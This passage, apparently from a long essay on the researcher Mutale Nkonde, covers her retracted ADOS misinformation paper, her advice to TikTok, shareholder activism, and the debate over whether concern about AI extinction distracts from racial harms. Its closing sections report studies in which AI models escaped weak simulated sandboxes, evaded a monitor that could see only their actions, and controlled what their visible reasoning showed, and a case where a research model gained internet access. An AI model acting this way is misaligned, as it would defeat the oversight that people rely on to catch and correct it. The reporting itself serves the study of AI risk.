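ADOS published a rebuttal in June 2021 and demanded a retraction. The journal, a Harvard Kennedy School publication, first asked a Harvard researcher outside its staff to review the paper. The reviewer suggested an innocent explanation for the spikes in activity. The founders might tweet about ADOS all the time and get more attention when news affecting Black Americans brings in a wider audience. The authors hadn't ruled this out, because they hadn't shown that the founders used the hashtag more often around such events.

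The second reviewer, Penn State political scientist Bruce Desmarais, tried to reproduce two of the paper's claims in *Post-publication review* (Desmarais, 2021). He could recover only 246,793 of the scraped tweets, about half. These all contained the search terms, so they would miss tweets in which ADOS supporters discussed the pandemic without the hashtag. He therefore picked 500 accounts at random from the collection, favouring those that tweeted most, and downloaded 335,092 of their tweets on any subject. From these he drew a second sample with the same number of tweets per day as the first.

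COVID-19 terms appeared in 3.2% of the recovered tweets and 4.6% of the broader sample. For comparison, Desmarais cited a study in which about 11% of Senate candidates' tweets in October 2020 concerned the virus. He thought the ADOS figure was not particularly high, but high enough to contradict the authors' claim that the network showed a "lack of concern". The figure probably understates the network's interest during the pandemic, because the study period began more than four months before American lockdowns.

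The claim about Boseman was wrong. Nkonde and her co-authors wrote that his death "barely registered", and pointed to the low number of #ADOS tweets on 28 August, the day he died. But his account did not announce his death until 10pm Eastern Time that night. The next day he was the subject of about 4% of the recovered tweets and 5% of the broader sample.

The four printed tweets could not support the broader conclusion either. The authors wrote that they "chose the ones that best illustrated the point we wanted to make". Such examples can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. About 1.1 million tweets in the firehose set carried the hashtag, so a pattern in one of every 10,000 tweets would still have given them 110 examples to choose from. Three of the four also came from the two founders, while the conclusion was about the whole network. A random sample, labelled by readers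 who did not know the hypothesis, would have been a fair test.

Nkonde and her co-authors (2021) conceded much of this in *Nkonde et al Response to the Misinformation Review*. They admitted that they had never settled who speaks for ADOS, which could be the founders, the people who tweet the hashtag, the local chapters or everyone the name describes. For example, a California chapter credited with winning the state's reparations task force had since broken with Carnell.

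They proposed the narrower finding that grievances about identity drew the most engagement under the hashtag on Twitter. They accepted that some of this engagement might have been critical, that they could not prove anyone's intentions, and that they had no evidence of effects outside Twitter. Even this finding would have needed more work, because the paper did not distinguish tweets chosen for their retweets from tweets chosen by judgment.

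The HKS Misinformation Review retracted the paper on 20 December 2021. Its editors wrote in the *Retraction note* (2021) that some of the principal conclusions could not be considered reliable or valid, and they called the episode "a failure of the journal's editorial process".

### Nkonde's defence

Nkonde argues that the journal should have shared the blame and helped to correct the paper. The journal's reviewers had passed the article, and every later objection concerned something already in the text. The journal advertised itself as a fast outlet for practitioners, and Nkonde and her co-authors said they had given up some academic rigour to be timely. She asked to work with the editors on an update. Desmarais's review partly supports her, because he wrote that before publication he would have recommended dropping the quantitative analysis and focusing on the leaders' tweets. That version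 would have been legitimate, but it would have lacked the conclusions about the network that made the article newsworthy.

She also argues that the journal gave in to a coordinated campaign. The authors said the paper attracted little notice until July 2021, when ADOS members began attacking them, their institutions and their funders online. The authors also listed journalists and researchers whom they said the movement had targeted since 2019. They reasoned that if such a campaign ends in a retraction, other groups will learn that harassment works and scholars will avoid controversial subjects. They also suspected that race and gender bias had influenced the process, since women led most of the work and several authors were Black.

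Universities should protect researchers from abuse, and a journal about misinformation should expect such abuse. But a hostile critic can still be right, and Desmarais's counts do not depend on whether anyone complained.

Nkonde and her co-authors' best argument concerned coded language. They said the reviewers lacked the cultural knowledge to hear "borders matter" as Black readers would, and that anyone spreading misinformation can escape criticism if researchers must prove intent. Most of the team could have used the name ADOS for themselves, so their reading deserves some weight. They could have checked it by asking a sample of Black Twitter users what the phrase meant to them, but they acknowledged they had not. The argument doesn't defend their claims about Boseman or COVID-19, which were about quantity.

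Finally, Nkonde argues that the research was useful because Black-led groups in Philadelphia used it to defeat ADOS's call to boycott the election. The paper left the campaign's results for future work, so no measurement supports that claim. One way to test it would be to compare how many voters left the presidential race blank in the neighbourhoods the campaign reached and in similar ones it did not.

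### What ADOS says, and the lawsuit

ADOS saw this as a wealthy university and a partisan campaign group attacking a small Black organisation. Herszenhorn reported in *Slavery Reparations Advocacy Group Files Defamation Lawsuit Against Harvard* that MoveOn employed five of the ten authors. The authors disclosed that MoveOn had supported the Democratic presidential campaign. In its rebuttal, which the blog Subrealism (2021) partly reposted, the movement cited the admission about choosing tweets as proof that the authors had started from their conclusion. ADOS denied "in the strongest terms possible" that it had used the news to manipulate Black people into voting Republican or not voting at all.

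In remarks carried by EURweb after the retraction, Carnell said the authors had blocked her on social media and ignored her calls. She also said the article had damaged a movement that was starting to get mainstream attention. Leo Carney, a co-founder of ADOS of Mississippi, wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that one researcher, Alexei Abrahams, had carried out both reviews at the movement's request. Carney was wrong about the external review, which Desmarais signed, and the journal's editors say they commissioned both.

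Carnell and Moore sued Harvard, MoveOn and the authors for defamation in July 2022. Among other things, they objected to a passage calling it "natural to suspect ADOS of being propped up by Russian activity". The authors had offered no evidence of Russian support and had said they would not base their argument on it, but the passage still raised the suspicion. The parties settled in May 2023, according to an editor's note in The College Fix's *Harvard 'misinformation' journal sued for defamation, false statements*. The note cites court records but gives no terms. The settlement doesn't establish whether the article was defamatory.

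Nkonde's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute instead attributes the affair to an online harassment campaign by "a far right group" and adds that the person responsible for giving in to it was later "fired". The far-right label fits ADOS poorly, because the movement campaigns for reparations and told its supporters to vote for Democrats in most races. "Anti-immigration" is better supported, since *Disinformation creep* called the movement nativist and populist and noted that Carnell had sat on the board of a group opposed to high immigration.

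The evidence does not support the claim about a firing. The profile names nobody, but according to Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023), Nkonde's allies blamed Joan Donovan, then research director of the Harvard centre that publishes the journal. Donovan sat on the editorial board but did not oversee the journal. She said its academic sponsor and Harvard's lawyers led the retraction.

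Harvard closed Donovan's research project, citing a rule that faculty members must lead such work. The Kennedy School says that she "was not fired" and that it offered her a part-time post, Quartz reported. Donovan disputes Harvard's explanation and gave her own in a 248-page complaint, which the Columbia Journalism Review described. None of these accounts attributes her departure to the retraction.

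TheGrio, a Black news outlet, removed a video of Nkonde from its piece *Mutale Nkonde on combatting racial bias in technology* because the video did not address the retraction. Critical Race Digital Studies still lists the paper among her selected publications.

### Advising TikTok

Nkonde was already advising TikTok on what it should allow users to post when the paper appeared. The company set up its US Content Advisory Council in March 2020. In *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*, Pappas (2020) wrote that TikTok would ask outside experts for "unvarnished views" on its policies, including those on misinformation and hate speech. The council would meet TikTok's American managers, and its first meeting would cover election interference. Pappas did not offer the council a vote on policy or the power to restore deleted videos, or promise to publish its advice.

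Nkonde was not among the seven founding members. She joined in June, the month TikTok apologised to Black creators after posts tagged #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd appeared to have no views (Fortune, 2020). In July, Black creators said that TikTok was still taking down, muting or hiding their videos (McCluskey, 2020, *Black TikTok Creators Say Their Content Is Being Suppressed*).

About eight months after the apology, Nkonde said that TikTok had increased its equity efforts since she joined and brought in more Black advisers. NBC News' *Months after TikTok apologized to Black creators, many say little has changed* reported her remarks alongside mixed reactions from creators, some of whom had noticed a more diverse home page. More advisers and more effort do not show that TikTok was wrongly removing fewer posts by Black users. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) used interviews to study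 how Black women and non-binary creators experience its moderation, but interviews cannot show this either. TikTok could find out by giving its moderators and software matched posts that differ only in dialect or the speaker's race.

There is a good case for joining such a council, because an adviser can object to a policy before it affects millions of people and may hear about problems that outsiders would take years to find. The risk is that the company gains a respected critic's name and can ignore what she says in private. Nkonde's comments to NBC illustrate the risk, because she was a known critic of racist technology vouching for a company she advised, and outsiders could not check her assessment. Advisers could reduce this risk by insisting that the company publish their recommendations and its replies, and by resigning if it refuses.

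### Pressure from shareholders

In 2025 AI for the People took up shareholder activism, which puts public pressure on companies. Investors who own enough stock can propose that a company do something, such as report on discrimination by its software. Shareholders vote on the proposal at the annual meeting, though the vote is usually advisory. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) lists bias, surveillance and misinformation among the subjects of recent proposals. Critical Race Digital Studies reports the move into shareholder activism but does not name any company AI for the People has targeted or any proposal it has filed.

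Founders can block shareholder proposals at some of the largest firms. According to figures from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's stock but controlled 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. A proposal about false information from Google's AI won 28.9% of independent shareholders' votes, according to Open MIC, which organises such campaigns. That was about 14% of all votes if everyone except the two founders counted as independent.

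Campaigners may also find fewer allies than a few years ago. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the biggest investment firms, have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals.

Shareholder activism suits Nkonde's aims better than a private council. A defeated proposal still leaves a public record of what investors asked for and how many supported it, while TikTok could ignore its advisers without anyone outside knowing. AI for the People could ask a company to publish the impact assessments that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would let it keep private. Publishing them would give outsiders the evidence they need to judge whether the company's software discriminates, even if Congress never passes the Act.

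## Does concern about extinction draw attention from racial harms?

Many people who study discrimination by AI think that talk of human extinction draws attention away from it. Nkonde works on the same harms, but she doesn't make that argument in her main articles and interviews about AI, nor does she discuss extinction in them. Her statement to the Senate forum, for example, is entirely about present harms. This shows her priorities, but not whether she thinks extinction is impossible, unlikely or a problem for other people to work on.

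### Nkonde's own words

Nkonde came closest to the subject in *AI*, a podcast interview with the designer George Garrastegui (2023). He joked that people might end up as batteries, as in the film *The Matrix*. She answered that this had really happened in 2016, when people manipulated social media to interfere with elections in the United States and elsewhere. She saw the damage to democracy as the large-scale disaster, and thought it had already begun.

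In the same conversation, she said that people can invent a technology and then decide it is bad for humanity, as they did with the nuclear bomb. She did not put AI in that category ("I don't want to get rid of it"). But she recalled being asked whether quantum computers, which she expected to make AI faster, would be a good thing, and she called the idea terrible because people couldn't yet manage the systems they had. Her reasoning is close to the view that present problems should come first, and also to what people worried about extinction say when they ask companies to slow down.

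She also told Garrastegui that AI isn't sentient and can't make leaps of its own. Anyone who believes this will find a machine takeover hard to imagine. But a system doesn't need to be sentient to do damage its makers can't stop, and her description of what AI could do is now three years old.

Her other work from the period has the same priorities. In her Mashable column, reprinted as Dayton Weekly's *Could ChatGPT erase a legacy of Black excellence?*, her alarming example is a judge in Colombia who used ChatGPT in a ruling. She asks readers to imagine a ruling based on New York's stop-and-frisk records, from years when the police stopped huge numbers of innocent Black and brown men. The VII Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real* introduces a 2024 interview with her about racism in image generators and mentions that she helped the Congressional Black Caucus develop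 its AI policy that year. The Oxford Internet Institute lists a TIME article from November 2023 on Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI. The subject lends itself to discussing extinction, but the article's summary mentions only the future development and governance of AI.

Worth reported Nkonde saying in an interview that telling companies to stop collecting data would mean telling them to stop developing AI, which was "not a national priority" because China and other governments would carry on. Opponents of a pause in AI development use the same argument. She may have been describing Washington's thinking more than her own, as she did elsewhere in the interview.

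### The case for diversion

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. The letter cited a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and others. Gebru complained that the letter used the paper to support nearly the opposite of its argument. According to NDTV, Bender wrote that she was worried about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information, and that the danger had never been that AI was "too powerful".

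Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a more influential text, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so heads of the companies building the most powerful AI were now asking governments to worry about its dangers.

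Their critics start from the premise that newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and that an apocalypse makes a better story than a rejected rental application. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, as saying that other important risks don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention".

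Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November seemed to prove her right. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the summit and the prime minister's separate conversation with Elon Musk on its last day pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate. The government had limited the summit to the most advanced general-purpose models, which excluded tenant-screening scores and face scanners like the one proposed for Atlantic Plaza Towers.

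The critics add that talk of extinction suits the companies, because it makes their products seem very powerful and leads lawmakers to turn to them for advice. Peta Masters, a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Falling Sky*, pointed to the conflict of interest when technology executives lead public debate about the ethics of their own products.

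Meanwhile, people already harmed by AI have to wait. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender (2023) cited routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They called these harms the real threat and extinction an imagined one. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Jalil Richardson suffered one such harm when he spent 86 days in jail after a false facial recognition match.

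Musk is the critics' best example. He signed the pause letter, which asked the world to prepare for a future danger, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Yet Nkonde told Garrastegui that after he bought Twitter, he got rid of its responsible AI team. That team worked on dangers that AI already posed.

### The reply

People who worry about extinction mostly deny that anyone has to choose between preventing it and addressing present harms. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. His institute's letter had also warned about AI-written propaganda, a present harm. When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, listed systemic bias among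 the other urgent risks and said societies can manage several at once.

The Center also argued that the two problems share causes and remedies. In its view, companies release systems before they understand them, and other people are harmed, whether the system misjudges tenants or helps a terrorist. In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023), it supported making developers legally liable for the damage they do, having regulators examine systems before release, and keeping people in charge of automated decisions. Nkonde asked the Senate forum for versions of the first two in November 2023.

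The size of the danger also matters. Extinction would kill the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers along with everybody else, so protecting Black people in the long run requires preventing it. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. Hendrycks told Reuters that it is sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

This calculation is only as reliable as its 1% estimate. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put it at 10% to 20%. Both know the technology well, but nobody can check their judgments against a record of past extinctions. Those judgments justify spending a lot of effort on the problem,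 but they don't show that all the money should go there before any is spent on fixing face scanners.

The companies' motives are a good reason to distrust executives' advice on regulation, but not to dismiss the risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it. Bias is real even though companies also have a financial interest in playing it down.

### Has attention moved?

Erich Grunewald (2023) tried to test the diversion argument empirically in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He looked at new policies, internet searches, AI ethics campaigners' Twitter followings, and funding for organisations that work on current harms. He also asked whether worry about climate change had crowded out older environmental causes. He found no sign that present harms had lost attention or money since extinction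 risk from AI entered the news, though he considered none of this evidence conclusive.

Grunewald was right to be cautious. ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI in general, so interest in bias could have grown and still been smaller than it would have been without the concern about extinction. If newspapers ran 100 stories on AI bias and 10 on extinction in one year, then 150 and 200 in the next, coverage of bias would rise by half, but its share of the total would fall from 91% to 43%. The rise matters to a reader, who can read more, but a committee with a fixed number of hearings has to care about the share. Grunewald was also writing for a movement that puts much of its money into preventing extinction, so his readers had reason to welcome the result.

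Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran a more rigorous test. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others headlines about its benefits, then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

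The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which they already worried about much more. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. That is an advantage over Grunewald's trends. The experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make the public stop caring about discrimination.

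The study doesn't establish what happens in Congress. Survey participants can be very worried about two things at once, but a senator can't hold two hearings at the same time. Reading a few headlines also influences people less than years of lobbying. The critics mostly complained about governments and the press, so a study of the public's feelings answers only part of their case.

Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, four years before the extinction statement, and it was already stuck in committee when ChatGPT appeared, so fear of extinction can't have caused it to stall. Nkonde gave Worth a different explanation. When she told people in Washington not to make AI racist, they replied that it wasn't racist and asked her to go away. She also mentioned that Donald Trump was president and that Mitch McConnell, a Republican, led the Senate. But the 2022 version also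 stalled, even though Democrats held both chambers of Congress and the White House.

Concern about extinction could still have diverted attention in a subtler way. Public interest in AI grew sharply after 2022, which might have been expected to win the AI bill more supporters, but its support in the House has barely changed. Perhaps support would have grown if lawmakers hadn't been busy with extinction, or perhaps Republicans would have opposed the bill regardless. Testing these explanations would require counting the hearings, staff hours and floor time that Congress gave to extinction and to racial harms before and after 2023.

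The Senate's AI forums lend the reply limited support. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine of them in the autumn of 2023, at the height of the panic about extinction. Only one was about guarding against doomsday scenarios. Others covered work, elections and copyright, and Nkonde wrote her statement for the one on privacy and liability.

### How speculative is the danger?

In 2023, when Hanna and Bender called extinction imagined, there was little direct evidence of AI systems escaping control, but there is more now. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. Overseers have relied on that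 reasoning to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it.

In one set of tests, the institute's researchers told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a program. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Escape is also no longer purely hypothetical. *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days.

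None of this establishes how likely extinction is. The institute's models were following instructions to escape, and the sandboxes were weak. A model that gets onto the internet is still far from being able to resist every attempt to shut it down. But losing control of AI would involve steps like these, and companies and governments can now observe some of them. "Speculative" was a fair description of the whole danger in 2023, but in late 2026 it describes the final outcome much better than the early stages.

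Evidence about discrimination differs in kind from evidence about extinction. Researchers can count how often a model penalises a dialect, and a wrongly arrested man can show the days he spent in jail. Extinction could never produce evidence like that in time to be useful, so it is reasonable for governments to act on weaker evidence when the possible loss is this large. It is also reasonable to act first on discrimination where the remedy is known and inexpensive, such as forbidding police to arrest someone on a face match alone.

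### Do the remedies compete?

Nkonde's main remedy is the impact assessment. The closest equivalent for extinction risk is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. OpenAI introduced them in 2026 and now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

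*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would stop one, or that the model will behave well even though it could do great harm. It might eventually rely on the judgment of other, trustworthy AI systems. The British findings bear on the argument from controls, because a developer can't use a monitor to show that a model is safe if the model can evade it.

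An impact assessment of a tenant-screening score covers one use of the software and its effects on particular groups, while a safety case for a frontier model covers everything the model might do, including in the laboratory before any customer uses it. Passing one test is almost no evidence of passing the other. A model could be fully contained and still penalise people who write in African American English. A tenant score could treat every applicant fairly, but it would pose no threat to humanity because it is a simple formula, not because it is fair.

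Like a safety case, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require the developer to produce evidence before release. According to Worth, Nkonde compared the Act to the way the Food and Drug Administration evaluates products. The comparison suits a safety case better, because a drug company has to convince the agency that its product is safe and effective before selling it, while the Act would let a company report a racial gap and go ahead. If Congress wanted the kind of regulator Nkonde described, it could require companies to argue, as in a safety case, that any remaining gap is acceptable.

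She also suggested in her Mashable column that developers hire independent experts to assess how a system will affect marginalised groups. Outside reviewers would also help with safety cases, because a company that has spent billions on a model will want to believe its own argument that the model is safe. But if Congress asked the FTC staff hired under the Act to review safety cases for frontier models as well, they would have less time for tenant scores, and the frontier models would probably take priority because a mistake there could be so much worse. Separate teams with separate budgets would prevent that.

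Bills that aim to stop AI development have less in common with Nkonde's programme. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported in November that the bill would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain warning traits. The ban would do little for someone like Richardson, because police can misidentify a man using much less capable systems. Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a company that tested its hiring software could still build a superintelligence.

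The ban also complicates the claim that companies benefit from fear of extinction. They may well benefit when governments talk about distant dangers and ask them for advice, but they would lose a great deal if the law banned what several of them are trying to build. The critics' suspicion therefore applies much better to voluntary promises and summit speeches than to the most serious proposals to prevent extinction.

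The proposed ban and the Algorithmic Accountability Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. If committees take up that ban and leave the next version of Clarke's bill to stall as earlier versions did, the critics will have better evidence than they have now that concern about extinction draws attention from racial harms, especially if lawmakers who once backed her bill say they ran out of time.
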